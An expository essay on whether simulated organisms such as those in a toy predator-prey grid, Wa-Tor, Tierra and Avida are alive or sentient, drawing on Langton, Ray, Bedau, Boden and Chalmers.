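# Are simulated organisms that feed, breed and hunt alive or sentient?

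## A simple predator and prey simulation, and the two questions it raises

Artificial life is a field that studies living things and lifelike processes by simulating or building them. Many of its products are computer programs in which simulated organisms look for food, reproduce and eat one another. In his survey *Artificial Life*, the philosopher Mark Bedau traces the field back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who devised a pattern on a grid of cells that could reproduce itself. Christopher Langton later coined the phrase "artificial life" and organised the first conference on the subject.

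Programs like these raise the questions of whether anything in them is alive and whether anything in them has experiences of any kind. The first question belongs to the philosophy of biology and the second to the philosophy of mind, and answering one does not necessarily answer the other. Both are hard to discuss in general terms because the answers depend so much on what a given program does.

### The example world

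The example world is a small invented program, about as simple as a world with hunting, breeding and inheritance can be. Its rules are these:

- The world is a grid of squares. Grass covers some of them, and when an animal eats the grass on a square it grows back after a fixed number of steps.
- Each animal is a record with four entries: its kind (prey or predator), its square, its energy and its sight. Sight is the number of squares over which the animal can detect food.
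- In every step the prey take their turns first and the predators second. An animal moves one square towards the nearest food within its sight, or in a random direction if there is none.
- A prey animal pays 1 unit of energy per step and gains 4 when it lands on grass. If it then has 10 or more, it splits its energy equally with one offspring.
- A predator pays 2 units per step and gains the whole energy of any prey it catches. It splits in the same way at 20.
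- The program deletes any animal whose energy has fallen to 0 or below.
- An offspring inherits its parent's sight with a slight random change, so that a parent with a sight of 5 might have young with 4.9 or 5.1.

"Prey", "eat" and "see" are labels for operations on records, and using them doesn't establish what the records are. Sight is the only trait that can evolve in this simulation. Prey that see further should find grass sooner, reach 10 sooner and leave more young, so average sight should rise slowly over the generations.

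A program of this type is an agent-based simulation, which keeps a separate record for each individual and updates it by rules, step by step. No rule specifies the size of the population or how it should change. Bedau points out that such models directly represent only the parts, and that the behaviour of the whole arises from their interactions. The example world closely resembles Sugarscape, a model by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell that *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) calls an archetypal agent-based model. Sugarscape's agents search for sugar within a limited field of vision on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. If they pursue only sugar, their distribution over the grid comes to resemble that of the sugar.

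Two steps are enough to show feeding, birth and death. Suppose a prey animal has 6 units and finds grass in both steps. A predator with 10 units catches nothing in the first step and one of the prey's young in the second.

| Moment | Prey energy | Predator energy | Change in the list of animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 10 | One prey record, one predator record |
| End of step 1 | 6 − 1 + 4 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 | None |
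| Step 2, after the prey's turn | 9 − 1 + 4 = 12, which splits into 6 and 6 | 8 | A second prey record appears |
| Step 2, after the predator's turn | 6 | 8 − 2 + 6 = 12 | One prey record disappears |

The computer's memory holds each of these numbers as a pattern of high and low voltages. At the start it holds one pattern for the prey's record, another for the predator's, and a table that marks which squares have grass. When the prey first eats, the processor reads the pattern for 6, works out 9, and writes the pattern for 9 in its place. It also changes the table to mark the square as bare. Nothing travels from the grass to the prey. The 4 that grass is worth is a constant in the program, and the square's entry in the table would be the same if grass were worth 40.

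At the birth, the processor changes the parent's energy from 12 to 6 and writes a new record in unused memory, with a slightly different value for sight. At the kill, it adds the 6 in the prey's record to the predator's energy and marks the prey's memory as free. On many systems, the voltages that store the prey's numbers remain until a later record needs the space, though no rule will act on those numbers again. All of this happens whether or not a screen displays it. Critics object that the simulation only describes an animal being eaten and that nothing has really been eaten.

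### Wa-Tor

The example world also has a well-known predecessor in Wa-Tor, an ocean planet of fish and sharks that Dewdney (1984) presented in the *Scientific American* column *Computer Recreations*. His colleague David Wiseman wrote the first working version overnight, after the two discussed the idea at lunch.

Wa-Tor's ocean is a grid whose opposite edges join, so a fish leaving on the right comes back on the left. In each unit of time, every fish moves to a random free neighbouring point, or stays put if there is none. If there are fish on any of a shark's four neighbouring points, the shark moves onto one of those points at random and eats the fish there. Otherwise it moves as a fish does. A fish that reaches a set age leaves a newborn at the point it just left, and both then have age 0. Sharks breed in the same way at their own set age, and a shark that goes too long without eating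 dies. The user chooses five numbers: the starting number of fish, the starting number of sharks, the breeding age of each, and how long a shark can go without eating.

Wa-Tor records ages where the example world records energy. Its fish eat nothing and cannot starve. No trait varies from one fish to the next, so natural selection has nothing to act on, and the example world goes much further in this respect. Death works in much the same way in both. Dewdney's program stores the fish in an array, a table with one entry for each point of the ocean. Each entry holds the age of the fish at that point, or −1 if there is none. When a shark eats a fish, the program replaces the fish's age with −1.

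On screen, each fish was a full stop and each shark a zero. People still filled Wiseman's office to watch, cheering on the sharks and groaning when a large school of fish finally vanished. Their reaction is evidence about the people watching, who readily see animals in moving marks, and it would have been the same whatever the marks were.

Most early runs collapsed, either because the sharks ate every fish and then starved, or because they starved near a small cluster of fish that they never found. Dewdney and Wiseman noticed that collapse was more likely when the animals were more tightly bunched. They thought sharks crowded the edge of a school more because of breeding than movement, so they made the sharks breed less often. They then ran the simulation with 200 fish and 20 sharks on a grid of 32 by 14 points. Fish bred at age 3 and sharks at age 10, and sharks starved after 3 units of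 time without food. The populations were still rising and falling the next day.

### Population cycles without individuals

Numbers of hunters and hunted that rise and fall in turn look like a signature of life. The Hudson's Bay Company's records of trapped lynx and hare show such a pattern over half a century. Yet a pair of equations yields similar cycles with no individuals in it at all. Lotka (1920), in *Analytical Note on Certain Rhythmic Relations in Organic Systems*, derived them for a plant and an animal that feeds on it. The mathematician Vito Volterra arrived at them separately, prompted by figures on the catch at three Adriatic ports; Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, acknowledged that Lotka had already treated the case of two species. The Lotka-Volterra equations are:

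dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

Here x is the number of prey, y is the number of predators, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these numbers change. The constants a, b, c and d are positive. Without predators, the prey grow at the rate a. They lose bxy to predation, which includes both x and y because the number of encounters depends on how many there are of each. The predators gain cxy from the same encounters, and without food they die off at the rate d.

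The cycle follows from where the two rates change sign. Prey increase when there are fewer than a/b predators and decrease when there are more. Predators increase when there are more than d/c prey and decrease when there are fewer. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.02 and d = 0.5, which puts the balance point at 25 prey and 10 predators, and the simulation starts with 50 prey and 10 predators. At first the prey hold steady, while the predators grow at 0.02 × 50 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 per unit of time. Once there are more than 10 predators, the prey begin to fall. When the prey drop below 25, the predators fall too. When there are fewer than 10 predators, the prey recover, and once they pass 25 again, the predators start to increase.

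This cycle repeats exactly, forever. The quantity cx − d ln x + by − a ln y stays constant because its rate of change is (cx − d)(a − by) + (by − a)(cx − d) = 0. The combinations of x and y that share one value of it form a closed loop, and the two populations travel round that loop. For small swings about the balance point, one circuit takes about 2π/√(ad), or roughly 8.9 units of time with these numbers. Lotka had expected such oscillations to die away, as they had in the chemical cases he knew, and recorded his "considerable surprise" that they did not.

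The equations track two quantities, x and y, not the birth or capture of individual animals. In Lotka's version, x and y are masses of living matter. In Volterra's, they are numbers of fish that vary smoothly, so there can be 3.7 sharks. Dewdney described the equations as assuming a "continuous predator" in search of a "continuous prey". A computer that solves them updates two numbers, and neither is a plausible candidate for an organism.

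The same equations can also describe things that are not alive. Lotka ended his paper by noting that equations of identical form apply to certain chains of autocatalytic reactions, whose product speeds up its own formation. For the interaction term, Volterra modelled encounters between big fish and small fish on collisions between atoms in a gas, as Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction*. If chemicals can follow the same curves as hares and lynx, finding those curves in a program's output is no evidence that the program contains anything living.

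Dewdney found that his graphs of Wa-Tor, which simulates individual animals, looked more like the records of lynx and hare than like solutions of the equations. Populations in Wa-Tor can also die out, whereas Lotka proved that in his system the oscillations alone cannot bring either species to zero. These differences arise because Wa-Tor's animals come in whole numbers, are few, move at random and each have a particular location. Counters moved around a board by throws of a die would also give ragged graphs and extinctions. Population graphs therefore can't show that the prey in the example world are alive, but they don't rule it out, since real hares go through cycles too. If the prey are alive, the reason has to lie in what the individual records do or in how they descend from one another.

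### Weak and strong artificial life

A program can teach biologists something whether or not it contains life. For instance, Wa-Tor suggests that bunched populations are more prone to collapse, and an ecologist could check this. Weak artificial life is the claim that computer models can teach us about living things, which Bedau calls uncontroversial. Strong artificial life is the claim that some entities inside computers are, or could be, literally alive. Bedau separates this from the question of whether someone could build a living robot. He sees the difficulty there as more scientific than philosophical, since the builders would have to find suitable materials and processes. The philosophical dispute is about things that exist only within a running program.

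Strong artificial life does not imply that every simulated organism is alive. Someone who accepts it can think that the self-copying programs in Tierra, a digital ecosystem built by the biologist Thomas Ray, are alive but that Wa-Tor's fish are not. Holme and Tsvetkova quote a forecast from the early years of artificial life research that artificial organisms would emerge within fifty to a hundred years and would be "'alive' under any reasonable definition of the word". They add that, thirty years on, researchers in the field are somewhat more modest in their predictions.

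### Alive, conscious, sentient, morally considerable

The second question requires a definition of consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the usual one in *Sentience and Moral Status*: a being is conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. Any experience counts, including seeing a colour or following a line of thought.

"Sentience" is a more ambiguous word. Some writers use it for consciousness in general, some for the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and some, as Chalmers notes, for mere responsiveness to surroundings, with or without experience. In that last sense, the prey in the example world are sentient because they move towards grass when it is in range, and an automatic door is sentient too. Sentience in this sense doesn't show that the prey feel anything. The dispute over simulated animals is about feeling, and in it "sentient" means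 able to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure, pain or fear.

Moral considerability, which Chalmers calls moral status, is a further property. A thing has it if it matters morally for its own sake. A cup may matter to its owner, but nobody wrongs the cup by breaking it.

An oak tree shows why these properties need separate words. It takes in water and light, grows, heals over its wounds and drops acorns that become other oaks. It is alive on any ordinary view, but most people think it feels nothing. So even a conclusive argument that the prey in the example world are alive would leave open whether being chased is unpleasant for them. The oak's moral standing is less clear. Chalmers mentions a common view that trees matter morally to some degree in their own right, even though they are not conscious.

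We can also imagine beings that are conscious but not sentient. Chalmers describes "philosophical Vulcans", who perceive, think and pursue goals but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's travel, and concludes that a being can matter morally without having good or bad feelings. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer instead use the capacity to suffer or enjoy as the test. For a simulated animal, the choice between these views determines whether one should look for signs of pain in particular or for signs of any experience at all.

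The oak example shows that we can't infer feeling from life. But feeling might still require life. If so, showing that simulated animals are not alive would also show that they feel nothing. The prey that disappeared in step 2 may have been alive and felt nothing, in which case the predator ended a life without hurting anyone. It may have felt something like hunger, however faint, as its energy number fell. Or it may have been neither alive nor sentient, and its disappearance was only a processor rewriting some voltages.

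Some philosophers and biologists define life by evolution and count as alive anything that multiplies, varies and passes on its variations. Others say a living thing must have a metabolism, or must build and maintain itself. Critics of strong artificial life hold that a simulated organism is only a description of an organism, and others doubt that any definition of life could settle the matter. Views also differ on whether simulated organisms feel anything. One approach is to test them for the markers that researchers use with real animals. Another view is that experience depends on a living body or a particular physical structure, and a third is that even very simple simulated animals can have a trace of sentience and a little moral weight.

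## The case that replicating, evolving programs are alive

### Langton's argument

The best-known argument for strong artificial life comes from Christopher Langton, who gave the field its name. He held that life is a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself. The same organisation can in principle occur in different materials. A running computer is physical, so if its parts were organised in the right way, it would contain real life.

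Part of the support for this comes from how bodies renew themselves. As *Farmer & Belin's Criteria of Life* (2010) records, the physicist Doyne Farmer and his co-author Alletta Belin called life a pattern in space and time, since the body replaces most of its cells many times while the pattern persists. This shows that an organism doesn't need any particular atoms, but not that it can do without the kinds of molecule it has, because the new cells consist of the same kinds as the old ones. Similarly, a candle flame still needs fuel even though its gas constantly changes.

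In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, Langton gives another reason not to tie life to carbon. All the life biologists have studied shares one chemistry and a common ancestry, so they can't easily tell which of its features are essential and which are accidents of history. He proposed making other examples of life. In 1986 he hoped for models so lifelike that they would "cease to be models of life and become examples of ..." (quoted in Rennard 2004, *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*). Steen Rasmussen argued for a similar conclusion from the premise that a universal computer can simulate any physical process.

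Langton thought that living things grow, reproduce, metabolise and respond to their surroundings for purposes of their own. He did not think that doing these things was enough to make something alive, just as being black is not enough to make something a raven. An artefact gets its purpose from whoever puts it together, whereas an organism comes from another of its kind by growth and division. He proposed building a machine that then reproduces itself, and letting natural selection give its descendants purposes that no designer chose.

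The prey in the example world don't meet this condition, because the main program puts together every newborn. Thomas Ray's Tierra comes much closer.

### How Tierra works

Ray is an ecologist who worked in tropical rainforests. In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles recounts that he wanted to see evolution happen faster than it does in nature. Each digital organism in Tierra is a program that copies itself. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) writes that digital organisms use processor time to organise computer memory, much as plants and animals use energy, mostly from the sun, to organise matter. Whether processor time is energy in any sense that matters to life is a question about metabolism.

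A random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it. Ray therefore designed a virtual computer, simulated in software, whose language of 32 instructions tolerates such changes better. Its most important feature is how one piece of code locates another. An ordinary program jumps to a numbered address, which fails if the code there has moved. Tierra's language instead uses labels, which are short strings of two instructions that do nothing, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110, the same label with the 0s and 1s swapped. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind where their surfaces fit together.

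A run begins with a block of memory that holds about 60,000 instructions, which Ray calls the soup. He puts into it a single program that he wrote himself, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. The ancestor reproduces in four stages:

1. It searches for the label at its own beginning (1111) and the label at its end (1110), and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
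3. It calls its copying procedure, which has the label 1100 and copies the 80 instructions into the new block one at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a virtual processor of its own. Then it starts on another copy.

Making the first copy requires executing 839 instructions. Tierra's operating system gives each program short turns on the real processor. It also prevents programs from overwriting one another's memory, though any program can read and execute another's code. Ray likens this protection to a cell membrane that lets some things through.

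Variation comes from errors. The system flips a random bit somewhere in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions executed, and makes a copying error about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that copying error rate, roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of an 80-instruction program is flawed.

Once programs fill about 80 per cent of the soup, a routine that Ray calls the reaper kills whichever program is at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program generally moves up a place when it executes an instruction that causes an error. Faulty programs therefore tend to die early, and old ones tend to die before young ones. The reaper frees a dead program's memory but leaves its code in place, much as the voltages of a dead prey animal can remain in the example world.

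### Parasites and shorter replicators

When Ray first left Tierra running overnight, he thought he would be lucky to get a variant one or two instructions longer or shorter than the ancestor. Hayles reports that by morning Tierra contained an ecology.

One of the most common new programs was a parasite 45 instructions long. It can arise from a single error that changes the ancestor's label for the copying procedure from 1100 to 1110, which is also the label for the program's end. A program with this error measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring have no copying procedure.

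Such an offspring cannot reproduce on its own. But it still contains the call for a procedure labelled 1100, and the search for that label continues into neighbouring memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions in each direction. If an ancestor is within that distance, the parasite's processor runs the ancestor's copying procedure. The procedure uses the location and length held in the processor, which are the parasite's, so it copies the parasite. Control then returns to the parasite's code.

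Other kinds followed. The lengths in this table and the corresponding abilities come from Ray's 1991 paper and his longer account, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*.

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own code |
| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's copying procedure |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own code; the 45-instruction parasite soon dies out around it |
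| New parasite | 51 | With a neighbour's copying procedure, including that of resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own code, and with the processors of parasites |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Only when it lies next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | By capturing processors as they pass between social programs |
| Shortest self-replicator | 22 | With its own code, in 146 executed instructions |

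Ray tested some of these relationships directly. He paired fifteen variants of the 51-instruction parasite with a resistant host, and only one could persist. In another experiment, he started with twenty host programs of different lengths and switched off mutation, and after 30 million executed instructions only eight lengths were left. When he added the 45-instruction parasite and repeated the run, sixteen were left, counting the parasite.

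Short programs did well in many runs because every program got turns of the same length, and a short program needs fewer turns to copy itself. Some programs also evolved less obvious ways to copy themselves faster. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, while the ancestor copied one. This cut the time spent on checking and jumping back. Programmers call this technique loop unrolling, and nobody had put it into Tierra.

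### Is this predation?

The 45-instruction parasite runs the host's copying procedure with its own processor and in its own turns, and the copy goes into memory that the system has assigned to the parasite. It gets only information from the host. Unlike a predator, it does not kill another organism or get energy from its body. Ray notes that the host is harmed only because it has a new competitor.

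Hyper-parasites are more like predators because they take processor time, Tierra's counterpart of energy. When a parasite's processor executes a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the hyper-parasite's code loads its own location and length into that processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Parasites die out as a result. A virus takes over a cell's machinery in a similar way. But no program consumes another's code, and only the reaper kills programs.

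In the example world, predators eat prey because a rule adds the prey's energy to the predator's and deletes the prey's record. Tierra has no rule about parasites. Parasitism arose because programs could execute one another's code and some happened to lack code that others had. Nothing in Tierra resembles hunting as closely as the example world's predation does, but its parasitism depends less on what its author wrote in. The numbers of hosts and parasites also rise and fall in Lotka-Volterra cycles, but such cycles are not evidence of life.

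Hayles objects that terms such as "parasite" and "mother cell" turn the execution of code into a story about creatures struggling to survive. She points out that Tierra's output is a set of bar charts showing how many programs there are of each length, and that people work out the "strategies" afterwards by reading the code. But at least some of the story remains true in plainer words. Some programs contain no copying procedure, multiply by executing the procedures of other programs, and become rare when those other programs do. Calling these programs "creatures", however, implies that they are alive, and that needs an argument.

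### Ray's reasons for calling it life

Ray wrote that he wanted "to synthesize rather than simulate life". He counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that produces structures and processes nobody designed or foresaw. He doubted that people would ever agree on a definition of life that allowed for non-carbon forms, and offered this one as his own.

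Self-copying matters to Ray because it changes how selection works. In most simulations of evolution, an organism is a record with a preset list of genes. The simulator copies the record if it passes some test, so the programmer decides in advance what counts as success. Ray calls these simulations "dead ended, not alive". His description exactly fits the example world, where sight is the only gene. When programs copy themselves, success is whatever leads to more copies, and that changes as the neighbours change. For example, a program that lacks a copying procedure dies out if it is alone in the soup but has an advantage if it is surrounded by ancestors.

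His other main reason is that Tierra does not represent a species, an ecosystem or anything else. In *Synthesis and Simulation*, Ray says that natural evolution in a digital medium is no more a model of life on Earth than evolution on another planet would be. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes Tierra for a model of terrestrial life, but on its own it does little to show that the programs are alive. The shifting pattern on a screensaver isn't a model of anything either, and nobody thinks it is alive. Another of Ray's remarks is less helpful to his case. Explaining why his programs could not escape and spread like computer viruses, he wrote that on a real computer they would be "nothing more than data", which is much the same as what critics of strong artificial life say.

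So Ray's case depends mostly on evolution, and on whether Tierra's evolution is open-ended, as he said it was. About a decade later, Bedau wrote that nobody had yet made a system in which adaptive complexity continues to evolve without limit. Some of Ray's own results are also a reason for caution. In runs that favoured short programs, each population shrank to a minimum length (22 instructions in some runs, 27 or 30 in others) and stayed there, however long the run continued. When he removed the advantage of being short, programs stayed at about the ancestor's length for a long time and then abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800 instructions. That is more impressive, but longer programs are not necessarily more complex. Later systems, such as Avida, provide more evidence about how far this kind of evolution can go.

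### Farmer and Belin's list

Farmer and Belin listed eight properties of living things. Rennard calls their list the most famous definition of this type in artificial life. Here is how Tierra's programs and the prey in the example world compare on each property.

| Property | Programs in Tierra | Prey in the example world |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in space and time | Yes: a sequence of instructions that could sit anywhere in memory | Yes: a record that could sit anywhere in memory |
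| Self-reproduction | Yes, though parasites need a host | No: the main program makes the offspring |
| A stored representation of itself | Yes: its code is what it copies | Barely: it passes on a value for sight |
| Metabolism | Disputed: it uses processor time to organise memory | Disputed: it has a number labelled "energy" |
| Functional interaction with the environment | Yes: it claims memory and executes nearby code | Yes: it finds grass and makes squares bare |
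| Interdependence of parts | Yes: one wrong label can stop it reproducing | Weak: its four entries do little for one another |
| Stability under perturbation | Weak: it cannot repair an altered instruction | Some: it can regain lost energy by eating |
| Ability to evolve | Yes, in its length and its way of reproducing | Only in sight |

Tierra's programs do better than the prey overall, and clearly better on reproduction, self-representation and evolution. The prey do slightly better on stability, because a Tierran program does little to keep itself intact.

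Farmer and Belin thought that life comes in degrees. On that view, Tierra's programs are more alive than the prey, but that leaves open whether they are alive enough to be called alive without qualification. Rennard's more basic worry is that the list could only be based on life on Earth, so we can't tell which of its eight properties belong to life in general. Bedau objects that all such lists fail to explain why these properties should go together.

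### Life as supple adaptation

Evolution might supply that explanation. Bedau quotes a definition by the biologist John Maynard Smith, who regarded any population as alive if its members multiply, vary and pass on their characteristics. The prey in the example world meet all three conditions.

Most people will find this too generous, and Maynard Smith's own reason for the definition doesn't hold in the example world. He argued that natural selection could, given time, produce any degree of adaptive complexity in such a population. But in the example world, each prey animal would still be a record with four entries after a million generations. Even changes to those entries can stop mattering. If every prey animal always has grass within 6 squares, a sight of 7 and a sight of 70 lead to exactly the same moves, so selection can't favour the longer sight.

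Bedau's own proposal is stricter. He identifies life with supple adaptation, an unending capacity to find new and unpredictable solutions to unforeseeable changes. On his view, the whole adapting system, a population over many generations, is alive in the primary sense. A single organism is alive in a secondary sense, because it is related in the right way to such a system.

Tierra is a much better candidate than the example world. Parasites changed the conditions for hosts, resistant hosts then changed them for parasites, and each time new programs appeared that could cope. We can't tell from these runs whether this would continue indefinitely, so they support at most the claim that Tierra had supple adaptation for a while, or to some degree. Rennard reports that Bedau allows for degrees.

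Bedau defends the proposal that life is adaptive evolution by arguing that it would explain why living things are intricately organised, related by descent and hard to predict. It would even explain why they metabolise, because a physical system has to last a long time to adapt. In his view, whatever best explains these features is what life is.

One difficulty, which Bedau acknowledges, is that things that aren't alive also seem to evolve. Viruses and prions (misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold) evolve, though it is doubtful whether they are alive, and cultures evolve too. Anyone who thinks Tierra is alive because it evolves has to explain why its programs are more like bacteria than like parts of a culture, such as songs.

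### Boden's objections

The philosopher Margaret Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, gives several reasons to doubt that evolution belongs in the definition of life. If it does, the basic example of a living thing is a population that evolves over many generations. Yet a lion or an oak tree is a much more natural example than a population of lions.

Someone could try to keep the lion as the basic example by saying that an individual is alive only if it belongs to a self-reproducing species that has evolved. Boden replies that this casts doubt on whether mules, which are sterile hybrids, are alive. It also makes whether a lion is alive depend on other animals, when we would expect it to depend on the lion.

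If life requires evolution, a breeding population that had stopped evolving would not count as living, or would at best be "dormant". Boden also imagines genetic engineers creating an organism that copies itself perfectly and so can never evolve. Such an organism may be impossible, since the laws of physics may make copying errors unavoidable. But we seem able to conceive of it as alive, which suggests that evolution is not part of what "life" means. It would also be odd if creationism were false by definition, since someone who says that God made each species separately is making a mistake about biology rather than misunderstanding the word "living".

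Bedau's distinction between primary and secondary life answers some of these objections. A mule and a lion both count as alive because of their relation to the evolving populations their parents came from. Rennard thinks the proposal also handles viruses, spores and frozen sperm well. But he finds it highly counter-intuitive to treat life as a property of populations, and he says Bedau has no real answer to long periods in which a species stays the same. Bedau could accept that his view is counter-intuitive and reply that good theories often revise ordinary ideas. Boden agrees that they do. Despite her own objections, she provisionally keeps evolution on her list of criteria because it explains so much in biology.

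The perfect replicator is a harder case, and Tierra contains something very like one. When Ray wanted to study his programs' ecology without evolution, he set the mutation rate to zero. An ancestor in such a run measures itself, claims memory and copies its 80 instructions as in any other run. If being alive requires being able to evolve, as it does under Ray's own definition, then whether the ancestor is alive depends on a simulator setting that doesn't change its code. Bedau could say that programs saved from an earlier, evolving run are still alive because of where they came from, but that wouldn't apply to an ancestor that Ray had just typed in.

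Belonging to the right population also isn't enough to make an individual alive, because a dead lion comes from the same population as a living one. The two differ in what is going on inside them. Similarly, in Tierra, the reaper leaves a dead program's code intact in the soup, and other programs sometimes execute parts of it. The dead program has lost its processor and its claim to its memory, but its ancestry is the same.

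## The case that a living thing must have a metabolism

A living lion breaks down food, releases energy from it, and uses the energy and materials to maintain its body. These processes are its metabolism, and they stop when the lion dies. They give us a reason to call the lion alive that depends on the lion itself and not on its ancestors. The same reason applies to mules and to organisms that copy themselves perfectly.

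Metabolism seems to be the biggest problem for strong artificial life, the view that life can exist inside a computer. Boden lists nine properties that people normally mention when they describe life: self-organisation, emergence, autonomy, growth, development, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and metabolism. A supporter of strong artificial life can argue that the first eight are abstract. Reproduction, for example, is self-copying, and a program can copy itself. Metabolism seems to be the exception because it involves energy and matter. Whether requiring metabolism rules out living programs depends on what "metabolism" means, and Boden distinguishes three senses.

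### Boden's three senses

In the weakest sense, to metabolise is to depend on energy to exist. The example world meets this condition because the computer needs electricity. If someone cuts the power while the program is running, the memory loses its contents and the animals are gone. Boden notes that Langton and Ray are quick to point this out. But a picture of a lion on a television screen also needs electricity to exist, and an active volcano needs huge amounts of energy.

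In the second sense, each individual has a limited supply of energy that powers what it does. It may be able to collect more, but when the supply runs out, its activities stop and it dies. The energy numbers in the example world only represent such a supply. A prey animal loses 1 unit per step and gains 4 from grass, but these units don't power its movement. If we removed the rule that deletes animals whose energy has fallen to 0, a prey animal that found no grass would go down to −1, −2 and so on, and would keep moving one square per step. The computer's processor carries out the movement, and it draws about the same electricity whether the animal's energy number is 9 or −9.

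Boden mentions more elaborate simulations that divide an animal's energy among its drives, so that it might have enough left to mate but not to fight, though these energy levels are still only numbers.

Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two simple robots that have a metabolism in the second sense and use real energy. His mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, moved around the floor on battery power and stopped from time to time to recharge. A tortoise with a flat battery stops without anyone having to write a rule for it. Boden accepts that such robots would be alive if life required only this kind of metabolism. But that wouldn't support strong artificial life, which claims that organisms existing only in a computer can be alive.

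In the third sense, a living thing uses and budgets energy and matter to build and maintain its own body, as well as to power its behaviour. The second sense doesn't cover how the body is built or maintained. For example, Grey Walter supplied the tortoises' motors and casings, and recharging a battery does nothing to repair them. Boden thinks biologists normally use the third sense, because one of the main things they are trying to explain is how a body comes into existence and lasts until death.

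She argues that maintaining a body takes complicated chemistry. An organism can't create matter from nothing, so it has to synthesise its molecules from others. Like every physical thing, it also tends towards disorder, so it has to keep taking in energy just to stay as it is. An organism that took in energy only when it needed it would be in danger at the first shortage. One that can store a surplus does far better, but it has to convert the energy into a form it can store, break that down later, and deal with the waste. It also needs a form of energy that all its internal processes can use. Life on Earth has only three of these "currencies", one of which is the molecule ATP.

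Nothing in the example world does any of this. A prey animal's "body" is a record with four entries, which stays in memory as long as the computer has power. The prey does nothing to keep it there. It loses a unit of energy in each step, but none of that energy is used for repairs, because the record doesn't wear out.

Adding more chemistry to the simulation wouldn't change this. In the computer game *Creatures*, players raise small animals called norns. Each norn has up to 255 simulated chemicals that react according to rules. Some reactions stand for the breakdown of glucose and others for the production of antibodies. The game's main designer, Steve Grand, regards norns as primitive forms of life. Boden replies that norns contain no actual glucose and therefore have no actual metabolism. She adds that the game doesn't even simulate real molecules in a chemically plausible way.

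### Processor time as energy

A better candidate for metabolism inside a computer is based on processor time, a real resource that programs need to run. A processor can execute only so many instructions per second, and each one uses electricity. Suppose a computer draws 50 watts and executes 100 million of Tierra's instructions per second. Each instruction then uses half a millionth of a joule, and the 839 that the ancestor needs for its first copy use about 0.0004 joules. Programs compete for processor time, because a turn that goes to one can't go to another. The example world has no such competition, since every animal gets a turn in every step, however many there are.

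Ray only drew an analogy between processor time and energy. The physicist Christoph Adami goes further in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, writing that "the energy metabolism of the organisms" is central to Avida, a later system of self-copying programs. He says that processor time plays the role that a carbon source such as sugar plays for bacteria in a dish.

Avida gives each program a basic amount of time in proportion to its length. A program gets extra time if it reads numbers from its environment, performs certain logical operations on them and writes out the results. Adami compares these operations to chemical reactions that release energy, with the numbers as the raw material and the result as the product, so he calls the code that performs them "metabolic genes". Most runs start with a program of 20 instructions that can only copy itself. Programs of several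 hundred instructions readily evolve from it, and they perform a good fraction of the 78 operations that are rewarded with extra time.

Adami's comparison fails in one respect. A bacterium gets energy from the sugar it breaks down, whereas a logical operation releases no energy and uses some electricity. The program gets its bonus only because someone has set Avida to reward that operation, and the experimenter could just as easily reward a different one. But an arbitrary reward can still be real. A biscuit feeds a dog that gets it for giving its paw, even though the owner could change the arrangement at any time.

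The more important difference is that some of the biscuit becomes part of the dog. Boden argues that a system doesn't metabolise in the third sense just by using electricity, or by assigning "notional 'parcels' of computer power" to different functions. The word "notional" fits the energy numbers in the example world better than Tierra's shares of processor time, which are real. But the rest of her point applies to Tierra too. A Tierran program uses its processor time to write copies of itself elsewhere in memory. It doesn't use any of that time to keep its own instructions in place, because the computer's memory does that.

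| Case | What runs out | What stops | What happens to the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey in the example world | An energy number | Nothing, until a rule deletes the record | The record doesn't decay |
| Program in Tierra | Turns on the processor | Copying | The code stays as it was, apart from random errors |
| Grey Walter's tortoise | Charge in the battery | Movement | The casing and motors stay as they were |
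| Bacterium | Food | Growth, movement and eventually repair | It breaks down, unless it can become dormant |

Programs in Tierra and Avida therefore come close to metabolising in the second sense. They compete for the limited physical resource they run on, although they can't store it as a tortoise stores charge. They don't metabolise in the third sense.

Boden's argument is stronger against the programs that Ray and Adami actually ran than against every program that someone could write. Suppose that in a version of Tierra, each program carried a spare copy of its code and used some of its processor time to correct errors caused by random bit flips. A program that stopped doing this would gradually decay. It would be maintaining itself, and using a real resource to do so. Boden would presumably still deny that it had a metabolism, because it would make no new material. The memory chips would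 stay the same and only the voltages in them would change. Whether this matters depends on what we count as the program's body. The program maintains its body if that body is the pattern of voltages, but not if it is part of the chips.

### What controls the flow of energy

In *Metabolism and the problem of its universalization*, Bergareche and Ruiz-Mirazo (1999) propose a definition of the third sense meant to cover any metabolism, not only those based on the chemistry of life on Earth. They observe that people tend to think of metabolism either as a network that produces its own components or as a way of managing energy, but they consider the two inseparable. They define a metabolism as a physical system that produces its own components and keeps renewing the controls that direct energy into producing them.

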